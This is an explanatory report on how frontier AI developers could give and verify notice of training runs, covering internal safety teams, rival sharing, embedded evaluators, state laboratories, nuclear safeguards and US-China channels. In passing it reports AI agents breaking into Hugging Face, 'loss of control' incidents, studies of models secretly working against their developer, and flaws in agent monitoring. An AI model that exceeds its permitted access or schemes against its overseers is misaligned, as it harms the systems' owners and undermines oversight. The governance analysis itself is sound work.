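Suppose the engineers preparing Company A's run send their plan to the company's safety team in January. The team can ask for tests at set points during training, prepare to monitor the model, and advise the company's leaders to postpone the run. It can do this within days, and it can check the plan against the code and the chip schedule without secrets being shared outside the company.

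The large developers already have internal bodies that could receive notice of a training run. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison posted on the forum LessWrong, describes several. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group evaluates models and reports to the company's leaders and a board committee. Google DeepMind has internal councils that review its response when a model reaches an alert threshold. Anthropic takes high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group that has no financial stake in the company and appoints some of its directors. These bodies deal mainly with the capabilities a model turns out to have, so notice of a run would involve them earlier.

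An internal notice gives outsiders no independent assurance, because the developer employs the people who receive it. Executives can overrule a safety team, and employees who take their concerns elsewhere may lose their jobs. In 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the stated reason was that they had shared information improperly during an outside collaboration. He takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified, but thinks they could discourage other staff from talking to evaluators.

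Internal notice can still make it riskier for a company to lie to a regulator later. It leaves a dated record that an investigator could compare with what the company told the regulator, and it lets more people know about the run. In the earlier example, each person who knew about an undeclared run had a 1% chance of reporting it. If 20 people were running it and the company also had to tell a safety team of 30, the chance of at least one report would rise from 18% to 39%.

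### Notice between rivals

Company A's safety team could also send the notice to Company B's safety team. That team knows from its own work roughly how many chips and weeks such a run takes, and it has a commercial interest in catching a false figure. If Company A expects its model to be much better at hacking, Company B can check its own defences before the run ends.

Rival safety teams already share some of their findings. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* describes how the two companies tested each other's models in 2025. Anthropic argued that organisations should compare notes on such tests because no single team can think of every useful scenario. But test results for an existing model reveal much less about a company's plans than a notice of its next run.

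A notice could make a rival less careful. Suppose Company B plans to release a model on 1 June after eight weeks of testing, then learns from a notice that Company A's training run will end on 22 March. Company B might move its release up to early May and test for only four weeks.

Competition law is another obstacle. Companies that know each other's future plans can avoid competing without an explicit agreement, so authorities are suspicious when rivals share such plans. For years, US authorities had guidance describing exchanges of price and cost data that they would normally not challenge. It was written for health care but used more widely. A third party had to manage the exchange, the data had to be more than three months old, and at least five companies had to contribute, with none supplying more than a quarter of any figure. The authorities withdrew this guidance in 2023. Even under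 the old rule, a notice that Company A sent in February would not have been old enough to share until more than a month after its run ended.

In the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, Congress protected companies from antitrust liability for exchanging details of cyber threats, though it gave the law an expiry date. Developers' safety teams would need a similar exception, or at least clear advice from antitrust authorities, before they could comfortably exchange training plans. Even then, a company that received a false notice could do little except complain or stop sending its own.

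### A shared scheme or clearing-house

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues proposed a scheme in which developers would report safety information to governments, independent experts and one another. The ten researchers worked at universities, think tanks and Google DeepMind. Under their scheme, only governments would receive descriptions of current and upcoming training runs, including the compute, data and model design. Other developers and independent experts would receive test results, incident reports, evidence of dangerous capabilities, and descriptions of safeguards.

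The same paper's list of cybersecurity information also reserves details of training hardware, cloud providers and data-centre locations for governments. Company B might therefore learn that Company A's model had found unknown flaws in widely used software, but not that Company A would be training on 50,000 chips until 22 March. So although the scheme encourages rivals to share safety information, it excludes them as recipients of training notices.

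The two kinds of information overlap. A training method that makes a model safer may also be one of the company's most valuable secrets, and Kolt and colleagues don't give an exact rule for such cases.

Under their scheme, a developer would receive reports only if it also contributed them. This gives companies a reason to join, but a member could share test results freely while staying vague about its training plans. Kolt and colleagues also suggest that developers pay a deposit, refundable in stages if they took part in good faith. The deposit would have to be large. In the earlier example, a new model earned Company A $50 million a day, so a company that paid a $100 million deposit and left halfway through would lose $50 million, or one day's earnings.

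Companies may also fear that their reports will be used against them in court. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, citing the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Kolt and colleagues propose a law that would protect developers from liability arising from taking part in the scheme and punish negligent or deliberate misreporting. A purely voluntary scheme can't provide that protection or impose those penalties.

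Another proposal, from June 2024, would set up a clearing-house for reports of dangerous capabilities. A developer or independent researcher who discovered such a capability would tell a coordinator. The coordinator would pass serious reports to those who could act on them, such as government agencies, AI companies and cloud firms, before the public learned of them. Software companies already handle newly found security flaws in a similar way. In one example from the proposal, a developer finds before release that its model is good at hacking, and the government and AI companies use that ability to strengthen critical infrastructure.

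The proposal asks Congress to appoint a coordinator within the US government, so the clearing-house would not be an industry body. The proposal mentions the Frontier Model Forum only as one of several organisations that could lead work on a common vocabulary for reports. Experts consulted for the proposal thought existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague, which could lead nervous companies to report too much and others too little. A compute threshold is easier to apply, but the clearing-house would act on evidence of a capability, which usually appears only during or after training.

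Congress has not created this coordinator, but in March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. None of these categories covers planned training runs as such, though a member might mention a run if the model behaved alarmingly during training.

The Forum's members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Neither xAI nor the Chinese developers belonged. An industry group can expel a member that breaks its rules, but it cannot fine anyone and has no power over companies that never joined.

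Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. It could help with notifications by agreeing on how to count compute.

A shared industry body could reduce the problems with secrecy and competition law by accepting sealed notices. A developer would file a notice before its training run, and the body would open it a year later, or earlier if a government asked. Rivals would learn nothing useful in advance, and the filing date would show whether the developer had declared the run beforehand. Sealed notices would help build the long-term record of voluntary notification that is now missing, but they wouldn't help anyone prepare for a run.

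### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI effectively announced a training run in August 2026 when it said that its "largest planned frontier RL run remains on hold" (RL is reinforcement learning), as quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) responded to the Hugging Face break-in and to early signs that the company's Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI would first do smaller runs to test its safeguards and gather evidence about the model's behaviour.

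The quoted statement shows that OpenAI had planned a very large run that had not gone ahead, but it does not give the run's planned compute or location. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August. Outsiders could hardly have confirmed the pause by measuring power use, because the company was still using chips for smaller runs.

In September OpenAI proposed that developers make a safety case for new training. Mowshowitz thought this plan, if genuinely and fully carried out, would be far better than current practice, though perhaps still not enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy. A safety case for training has to be different because the finished model does not yet exist. It can rely on results from smaller runs, the strength of the computer systems that contain the model, and a plan for when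 to stop. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop, which includes training.

A safety case for a training run would include much of what a notice contains, since nobody can judge whether a run is safe without knowing its size, data and site. The main question is who reads it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages: research, which includes training; use by employees; and release. A model needs a safety review to move to the next stage, and OpenAI also wants stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. The Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a board committee may oversee them. Even if OpenAI takes this process seriously, the notice stays inside the company.

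A developer's promises about training may also be hard to enforce. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* with Californian and European law in mind, and the framework's risk processes apply to models the company has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally. If OpenAI's promises about training appear only in its blog posts, California may be unable to enforce them as part of the framework.

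### What an evaluator inside the company could confirm

Embedded evaluators could give outsiders evidence from a company's internal records. To confirm Company A's notice, an evaluator would start with the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips and records how long each job ran. The scheduler's records would show the dates, the site and the number of chips. The evaluator could calculate the compute from these records and compare it with the figure calculated from the model's parameters and training tokens.

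Checking for undeclared runs requires records of every job on every cluster the company owns or rents. Suppose Company A also completed an undeclared run of 10^26 FLOP, which would occupy all 50,000 chips for 58 days, or 16% of a year's chip time. If the scheduler listed it as a single job, an evaluator could find it in minutes by sorting the jobs by size. Company A could instead split the run into hundreds of jobs with misleading names. An evaluator who picked 20 chip-hours at random from the year and looked up what each chip had been doing would have a 97% chance of hitting the undeclared run at least once (1 − 0.84^20), but would still have to recognise it.

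This calculation is relevant to an objection from Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that six people cannot audit a leading AI company because reading all its reports and test results would take most of their time. This is a good reason to doubt that a small team could review all of a company's safety work, but confirming a notice is a much narrower task, and random checks can cover a lot of chip time with little work.

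The company also controls the scheduler, so it could alter its records or leave out a cluster rented under another name. An evaluator would therefore need electricity bills and invoices from chip-makers and cloud firms as well. Private conversations with engineers and data-centre technicians and access to the company's internal messages would help, since a large run is hard to organise without mentioning it to colleagues.

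### The access granted so far

Three arrangements from 2026 show how much access companies have been willing to give. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the first, a pilot at OpenAI with METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the terms of METR's work at Anthropic. In November, four outside groups signed agreements with OpenAI: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

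| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | 21 July to 11 August | Announced 15 October | Four months, under a November agreement |
| Team | Two people | Six people | Six people |
| Subject | Monitoring of AI agents | Models, incidents and safety practices | Whether models secretly work against OpenAI's intentions |
| Access | Code and documents, on OpenAI's devices and premises | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams have | Agreed models, periods and questions |
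| Staff | Some technical staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff that OpenAI has approved |
| Publication | Broad summary; OpenAI could redact it, and the evaluators couldn't disclose the redactions | No veto; METR can publicly dispute redactions | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closest to the access an evaluator would need to confirm a notice. Anthropic compares it to regulators' practice of placing permanent inspectors in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But bank inspectors answer to an authority that can punish the bank.

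The sources describe the restriction on model architecture differently. NDTV lists architecture among the things METR may not see, while CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* mentions it only as something Anthropic may redact from METR's reports. The difference matters for checking compute because the architecture includes the number of parameters. Without that number, METR could still estimate compute from the chips and running time, but it couldn't do the second calculation that might expose a false figure.

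OpenAI's November agreements are narrower. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, using saved copies of the model and monitoring records. These materials give METR good evidence that the run took place and of what the model did during it. But OpenAI selected the run, so METR would need records of the company's other runs to confirm that it was the largest.

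Mowshowitz argues that these terms fall well short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman promised evaluators in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, makes the same complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She says that only two of the four groups really seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the two can talk substantively, so an engineer who wanted to mention an undeclared run would be unlikely to use this route.

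OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. One reason for its caution is that AI companies worry evaluators could take their secrets to rivals.

Evaluators also depend on the companies they assess. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to METR's *Featured Research*, but companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their evaluators. For its Frontier Risk Report earlier in 2026, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could decide which private evidence METR published but couldn't edit its conclusions, according to a copy of its announcement in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. According to a reader's comment on METR's *Frontier Risk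 Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR acknowledged in a footnote that a company could have left the process without anyone announcing it.

METR could probably confirm Anthropic's training notices if the two organisations extended their agreement, and it may already have some of the access it would need. It would need to see the job records and invoices for every cluster Anthropic uses, and the parameter count, even if it could not publish that figure. It would also need permission to tell the recipient within days, without Anthropic's approval, whether a notice was correct and whether METR had found any other large runs. If Anthropic later withdrew this access, METR would need to be free to tell the recipient the same day.

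## Why state-run projects and private companies comply differently

A private company and a military laboratory may send identical training notices, but they have very different things to gain and lose by sending them. METR can examine Anthropic's records because Anthropic invited it in, which could impress customers, recruits and lawmakers. A military laboratory training a secret model has little to gain from impressing those groups, and its staff could go to prison for showing METR similar records.

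### Where the line falls

A state developer is a government body, a military or a state-controlled laboratory that trains models, or a contractor that trains them for a government. A private developer is a company or any other group outside the state. Some developers are hard to classify as either.

Suppose the Pentagon hires Company A to train a model under a classified contract. Company A is a state developer for that run, because the government decides whether anyone outside may know about it. It remains a private developer for its commercial runs, even though they use the same chips and engineers. The label "state" or "private" therefore has to apply to each run rather than to the company.

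The classified run also leaves weeks of unexplained machine time in the company's records, where a recipient checking for an undeclared commercial run would find it. An official with a security clearance could certify that the hours went to government work, but the recipient would have to take the official's word for it.

A state-funded laboratory that publishes openly has few secrets to protect. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute with Chinese government backing, releases many of its models for anyone to download. If it plans to publish a model anyway, announcing the training run a few months earlier does it little harm. It may be more willing to do so than a company with a product launch to protect.

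Private companies can also be under strong state direction, and not only in China. In June 2026 US officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to cut off foreign users of two models, but Anthropic is still a private company. For notification, it matters more whether officials ordered the run, paid for it or can forbid the company to mention it. A Chinese company that trains a chatbot to sell is a private developer even if it follows official rules on what the chatbot may say. If a ministry forbids the company to notify a foreign recipient, the decision is the ministry's, and a foreign fine on the company is unlikely to change it.

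The last awkward case is a group with no legal home, such as volunteers in a dozen countries who train a model together without forming a company. They are a private developer, but it isn't obvious which government they should notify, and there is no firm to fine. A few rich donors could pay for a large run. At the rate used for Company A, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours, or $14 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. The group would probably rent its chips from a cloud firm, which does have a legal home, so reports from cloud firms would suit this case better than a duty on the group itself. US officials once planned to require such reports for foreign customers.

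### A condition for giving notice

A developer that considers only its own interests will give notice when

B + p × L > C

B is the benefit of notifying, and C is the cost. p is the chance that a developer who stays silent is caught, and L is its loss if caught. The figures below are invented. For a company, they are in millions of dollars. For a military project, they are on whatever scale its officials would use to compare a diplomatic gain with a lost secret.

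| | Company, no law | Company, legal duty | Military project | Military project, rival also notifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit of notifying (B) | 5 | 5 | 2 | 60 |
| Chance of being caught (p) | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Loss if caught (L) | 20 | 200 | 50 | 50 |
| B + p × L | 13 | 85 | 7 | 65 |
| Cost of notifying (C) | 30 | 30 | 100 | 40 |
| Gives notice? | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Without a law, the company stays silent because it would lose 30 by notifying and risks only 13 by staying silent. If a penalty raised the possible loss to 200, the company would notify as long as the chance of discovery was above 12.5%, because (30 − 5) ÷ 200 = 0.125.

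The same approach fails with the military project. Even if discovery were certain, B + L would be 52, well below the cost of 100. Better satellites and power meters might reveal the project, but they would not lead it to notify. Its behaviour changes in the last column because a rival government sends notices in return, which raises the benefit, and both sides agree on a brief notice that reveals less, which lowers the cost.

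The condition leaves out a third option, sending a false notice. A short notice with few details is easy to falsify, and a government could benefit from an exchange while hiding its most important run. The agreement in the last column would therefore still need some of the checks that the people running the military project dislike.

### Customers, liability and staff

Customers can give a company more to gain from notifying and more to lose if it is caught failing to notify. Most customers will never see a confidential notice, but a bank that builds services on Company A's models could require notification in its contract. The recipient of the notices would confirm each year that they had arrived, and the bank could end the contract if they had not. This works only for models that the company sells.

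Liability affects how much a company could lose by hiding a training run and how likely the run is to be discovered. Someone who sues a company in an American court can demand internal documents, so an undeclared run may be discovered years later in a case about something else. But a run that harms nobody may never lead to a lawsuit.

Staff mainly affect the chance that an undeclared run is discovered. Engineers talk and change jobs, and one who leaves Company A may soon work for a rival that would want to know about the run. Company A can punish people who speak out, but it usually can't prosecute them.

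These pressures are weaker for a company with little to lose. Suppose a start-up has $20 million left and expects its next model to make it either very rich or bankrupt. A fine of $200 million can cost it at most the $20 million it has. In the table, the loss falls back to 20, and the start-up stays silent, as it would without the law. Regulators could instead threaten something other than money, such as the firm's access to chips.

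### Secrecy, immunity and rivalry

Secrecy gives a state project more reason not to notify and makes a failure to notify harder to discover. Officials classify a project because they think disclosure would damage the country, so they would expect a notice to an outside body to cause that damage. Secrecy also limits whom staff can tell. An American on a classified project may take a concern to an inspector general or to the intelligence committees of Congress, but telling a regulator who has no clearance could be a crime.

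Legal immunity reduces what a state-run project loses by failing to comply. A government can generally be sued in its own courts only with its consent, and foreign courts rarely judge its military acts. If one agency fines another, the money stays within the government. Legislators can still cut the project's budget and ministers can lose their jobs, but only if someone with the power to act finds out about the failure.

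Rivalry can give a government reasons both to notify and to stay silent. A notice reveals to a rival how much compute the project has and when to expect results. But it can also prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, which is why Russia and the United States have kept exchanging notices of missile launches through much worse disputes. That benefit is smaller for training runs, since nobody would mistake a busy data centre for an attack. If governments came to fear that a rival's next model could give it a decisive military advantage, they would have more reason to explain their own runs, but also more reason to hide them.

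A government also has several decision-makers, whose interests can differ. A foreign ministry may get most of the benefit of a notice, in better relations, while the military bears most of the disadvantages. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts the foreign ministry, the intelligence and police ministries and the People's Liberation Army among the Chinese bodies with a stake in AI policy. It lists nine American agencies and offices, from the State Department to the NSA, and finds no single institution clearly in charge of testing models, deciding on releases or negotiating with China. An exchange of notices that would benefit either country as a whole could fail because one ministry objects.

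### What the law requires of state projects

Most rules on large models barely apply to state developers. Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities". The exclusion depends on purpose rather than ownership, so an arms manufacturer qualifies on the same terms as an army, but not if it also sells the system to civilians.

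The exclusion refers to AI systems, while the duty to notify applies to general-purpose models, so lawyers could argue about whether the exclusion covers a model sold only to armies. The case is clearer if a defence ministry trains a model for itself, because the ministry would not be bringing the model to market and would have nothing to notify.

A foreign state laboratory that openly published a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP could have to notify the European Commission. The EU AI Act's definition of a provider includes public authorities, and the Commission treats putting a model online for download as one way of bringing it to market. The Act exempts models built solely for scientific research. If the laboratory failed to give a required notice, the Commission would probably have difficulty collecting a fine from it.

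In the United States, the reporting duty of 2023 to 2025 applied to "companies" developing large models. That wording could cover a contractor training a model for the Pentagon, but not the Pentagon training one itself. The voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 counts its 30-day period back from the date a model is released to trusted partners, so an agency that never shares its model has no date to count from.

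State law is even less useful against federal projects. Under the US Constitution, a state can't regulate the federal government's operations unless Congress permits it. California's SB 53 also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, and its main duties fall on developers with large revenues, which a military laboratory doesn't have. A large company that trains a classified model is still a developer under California law. But if the state demanded a risk summary covering that model, the federal government would almost certainly object, and it would probably win.

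### China's filing rules and state laboratories

China's rules also concern products more than training runs. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes companies, universities and research institutes that develop the technology without offering it to the public there. Under Article 17, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Under earlier rules on recommendation algorithms, providers must file within ten working days of starting a service.

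If Company A were Chinese, finished its run on 22 March 2027 and opened the model to the public on 1 June, that filing would be due in mid-June, about 12 weeks after the run ended. The authorities would usually learn of the model earlier, because the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, oversees security assessments before deployment. But the rules set no compute threshold and don't require the company to announce a run. A laboratory that trained a model for the military, or only for its own researchers, would not have to file under them.

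Some state-backed laboratories go beyond the filing rules. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* describes a framework, written by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, that calls for tests of extreme risks before a model's release. China's cybersecurity standards committee has moved in the same direction. This is evidence that state funding and openness about safety can go together, but outsiders can't use it to judge laboratories that don't publish.

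A foreign government that wanted to be notified of Chinese training runs would also struggle to find the right office. Asia Society finds that Beijing still has no body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. The CAC knows about public services, while any military projects would answer to the military, so neither the CAC nor the military could be assumed to have a complete list of runs.

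### When the recipient's government also trains models

A government that receives notices may also be training its own models, which creates three conflicts. The first is commercial. If a company notifies a government whose own laboratory is working on a similar model, the laboratory could copy the company's plan or compete for the same chips and engineers, while the company would learn nothing in return. An American company might worry about this with the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department.

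Notification rules are also harder to enforce against governments than against companies. A regulator can fine a company for an undeclared run, but it would need unusual independence to expose one by its own government's military, and it might not even have the clearance to ask. The US faced a similar problem with nuclear regulation. After the Second World War the Atomic Energy Commission produced material for nuclear weapons, and from 1954 it both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. In 1974 Congress split it up and gave the regulation to a new body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC has no general authority over the government's own weapons plants, however, so the split resolved the conflict of interest for power companies but left most of the military side unchanged.

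The third conflict appears when the government passes notices on to other countries. Suppose American companies declare ten training runs in a year, the military carries out an eleventh, and Washington tells Beijing about only the ten. The national declaration is incomplete even though the companies reported all their runs accurately. Chinese officials would know that Washington could leave out its own runs, so they would discount the list and would probably leave their own military runs out of any list they sent back.

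An inspector general or a committee of legislators with security clearances could check the government's own training runs and confirm to the public each year that a complete list exists. That would help citizens more than it would help rival countries, which have no reason to trust another country's inspector general. To reassure a rival, a government would have to let someone it doesn't control inspect the runs.

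### The safeguards that nuclear-weapon states accepted

As the Arms Control Association explains, the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five states it recognises as nuclear powers to accept inspections. All five (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have nevertheless signed voluntary agreements with the IAEA. Each state offers a list of civilian facilities, and the IAEA chooses which of them to safeguard.

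ONR's *Voluntary Offer Agreement*, a page from the British nuclear regulator, says the five recognised nuclear-weapon states offered to accept safeguards on civilian nuclear sites mainly to ease other countries' commercial concerns. Those countries had to open their whole nuclear industry to inspectors and feared that this would put it at a disadvantage. Companies could raise the same concern about AI if they had to announce their training runs while state laboratories didn't. A government could respond by voluntarily giving notice of its civilian runs.

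The text of the American agreement, which FAS (the Federation of American Scientists) has published, contains several ways out:

- It excludes facilities associated with activities of "direct national security significance" to the United States.
- The United States draws up the list of eligible facilities and may add or remove any of them as it sees fit.
- It normally tells the IAEA before removing a facility that the agency has selected, but in exceptional circumstances it may do so without advance notice.
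- It may withdraw nuclear material from a safeguarded facility, again with advance notice if the material is going somewhere in the country that isn't on the list.
- It must consent to each inspector.

Under an AI agreement on these terms, the list might include Company A's data centre but would never include a military one. If the Pentagon took over Company A's chips for a classified run, the government could remove the site from the list. A rival would learn from the removal that something had changed there, but not what.

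The IAEA also inspects few of the facilities on offer. According to NRC's *U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, last updated in December 2020, the United States had listed more than 250 NRC-licensed facilities since the agreement began. The IAEA had inspected 12 of them since 1980, less than 5%, and was then collecting accounting data from four. Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament website, lists ten facilities under safeguards in 2022 across all five countries. The IAEA doesn't publish the number of inspections there. Low numbers make sense if the purpose is to show fairness to other countries' industries, since sending scarce inspectors to states that openly have nuclear weapons achieves little else.

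Inspectors can conclude much more about some states than others. The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) sorts 189 states by their agreements and by what the agency could confirm.

| States | Number | What the IAEA concluded for 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Full safeguards and extra access, evaluation complete | 74 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Full safeguards and extra access, evaluation continuing | 62 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
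| Full safeguards without extra access | 45 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
| Safeguards on specified items only | 3 | Items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities |
| The five nuclear-weapon states | 5 | Material under safeguards in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities or left as the agreements allow |

The IAEA gave assurance of completeness only for the 74 states in the top row. For the five nuclear powers, its conclusion covers a few sites that those states chose to offer, and it reached much the same conclusion for 2024. The agreements were never meant to cover these states' weapons programmes, so the conclusion does not apply to them.

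An AI scheme modelled on these agreements could give inspectors practice and show companies that state laboratories accept some of the same burdens, but it couldn't reassure anyone about military training. This is a bigger gap than it was for nuclear safeguards, because everyone already knew that the five had nuclear weapons and the treaty accepted it. No treaty specifies which countries may train very powerful models for their militaries, and rivals would most want to know about secret military runs.

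### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have started to build an official channel for AI, but neither government has said that it will carry notices of training runs. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that their last official talks on AI were in May 2024, and that Presidents Trump and Xi did not agree to start a new dialogue until May 2026. In Manhattan on 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion.

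The U.S. and Chinese governments reached agreement within a week. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, the summit produced plans for a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Berkowitz added that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

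In a speech on 10 November, quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement in command. They had also agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. Neither arrangement would cover notice of a planned training run.

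A week later, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), from the minor news site EconoTimes, still found no public statement on who would staff the channel, what counted as an incident or what should happen after an alert. China's summary didn't mention the topics Bessent had listed, so they may have been what the US hoped to discuss more than what both sides had agreed to discuss.

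The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said this meant that neither country should launch a major military operation without a person involved. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that no written statement from the talks included the understanding. It deals with how commanders use a model, so either military could honour it while secretly training any model it liked.

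The incident channel could still reveal a training run unintentionally. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told VOA that one kind of incident would be an accident or unexpected behaviour during AI research. If a model in training broke into a Chinese network, American officials alerting China would have to mention that someone was training it. In the same article, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, argued that each government would first need its own companies to report serious incidents to it. Training notices lack that first step in both countries, since neither requires companies to announce their runs.

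### Proposals for a fuller dialogue

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, has outlined a channel of this kind. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, makes early recommendations for a voluntary channel run by civilians and limited to the United States and China. The State Department could lead on the American side, with technical help from CAISI, and the foreign ministry could work with the CAC on the Chinese side.

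One argument for civilian hosts is that military channels tend to close when relations are bad. China did not answer calls on the leaders' hotline after American bombs hit its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after two aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. A separate defence telephone link needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call. That delay would be disastrous in an emergency, but it wouldn't matter for training notices, because developers plan large runs months ahead and a monthly letter would be enough. A training channel does need to keep working during a crisis, however, and the hotlines' record of doing so is discouraging.

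Elmgren and Koh define an incident as an event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent large-scale response. This definition excludes training runs that go as planned. They would also leave clearly hostile acts by either state to other channels, partly to avoid arguments over blame. That is a sensible limit for an emergency line, but it means the channel doesn't cover the state projects that worry the other side most.

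*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, the later proposal, by Godek and Elmgren, describes a dialogue in which the two countries would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set up procedures for notifying incidents, and review incidents afterwards. They model it on regular talks between the two countries' armed forces about safety at sea, and would adapt existing defence channels for military AI. Their summary doesn't list training runs, but notices could most easily be added to the routine information sharing, which covers risks, incidents and domestic governance. Officials could begin with something less sensitive than a notice, such as how each country counts training compute.

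In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that the two countries should limit the talks to a modest exchange of technical practice, without arms-control bargaining, and keep export controls off the agenda. They have a practical reason for caution, since talks in Geneva stalled in 2024. A notice of a training run would be hard to fit into such an exchange because it would reveal how much computing power a developer has.

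For China, that information is tied to export controls whether or not they are on the agenda. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. If a Chinese notice named a site in Malaysia and 50,000 restricted chips, American officials would know where to look. A Chinese company therefore has a reason to stay silent that an American one lacks, even if its run is entirely commercial. The two governments could reduce this risk by leaving the site and the type of chip out of the notice, or by promising not to use notices to enforce export controls. The first option would remove the entries that are easiest to check, and the second would require China to trust the United States to keep its promise.
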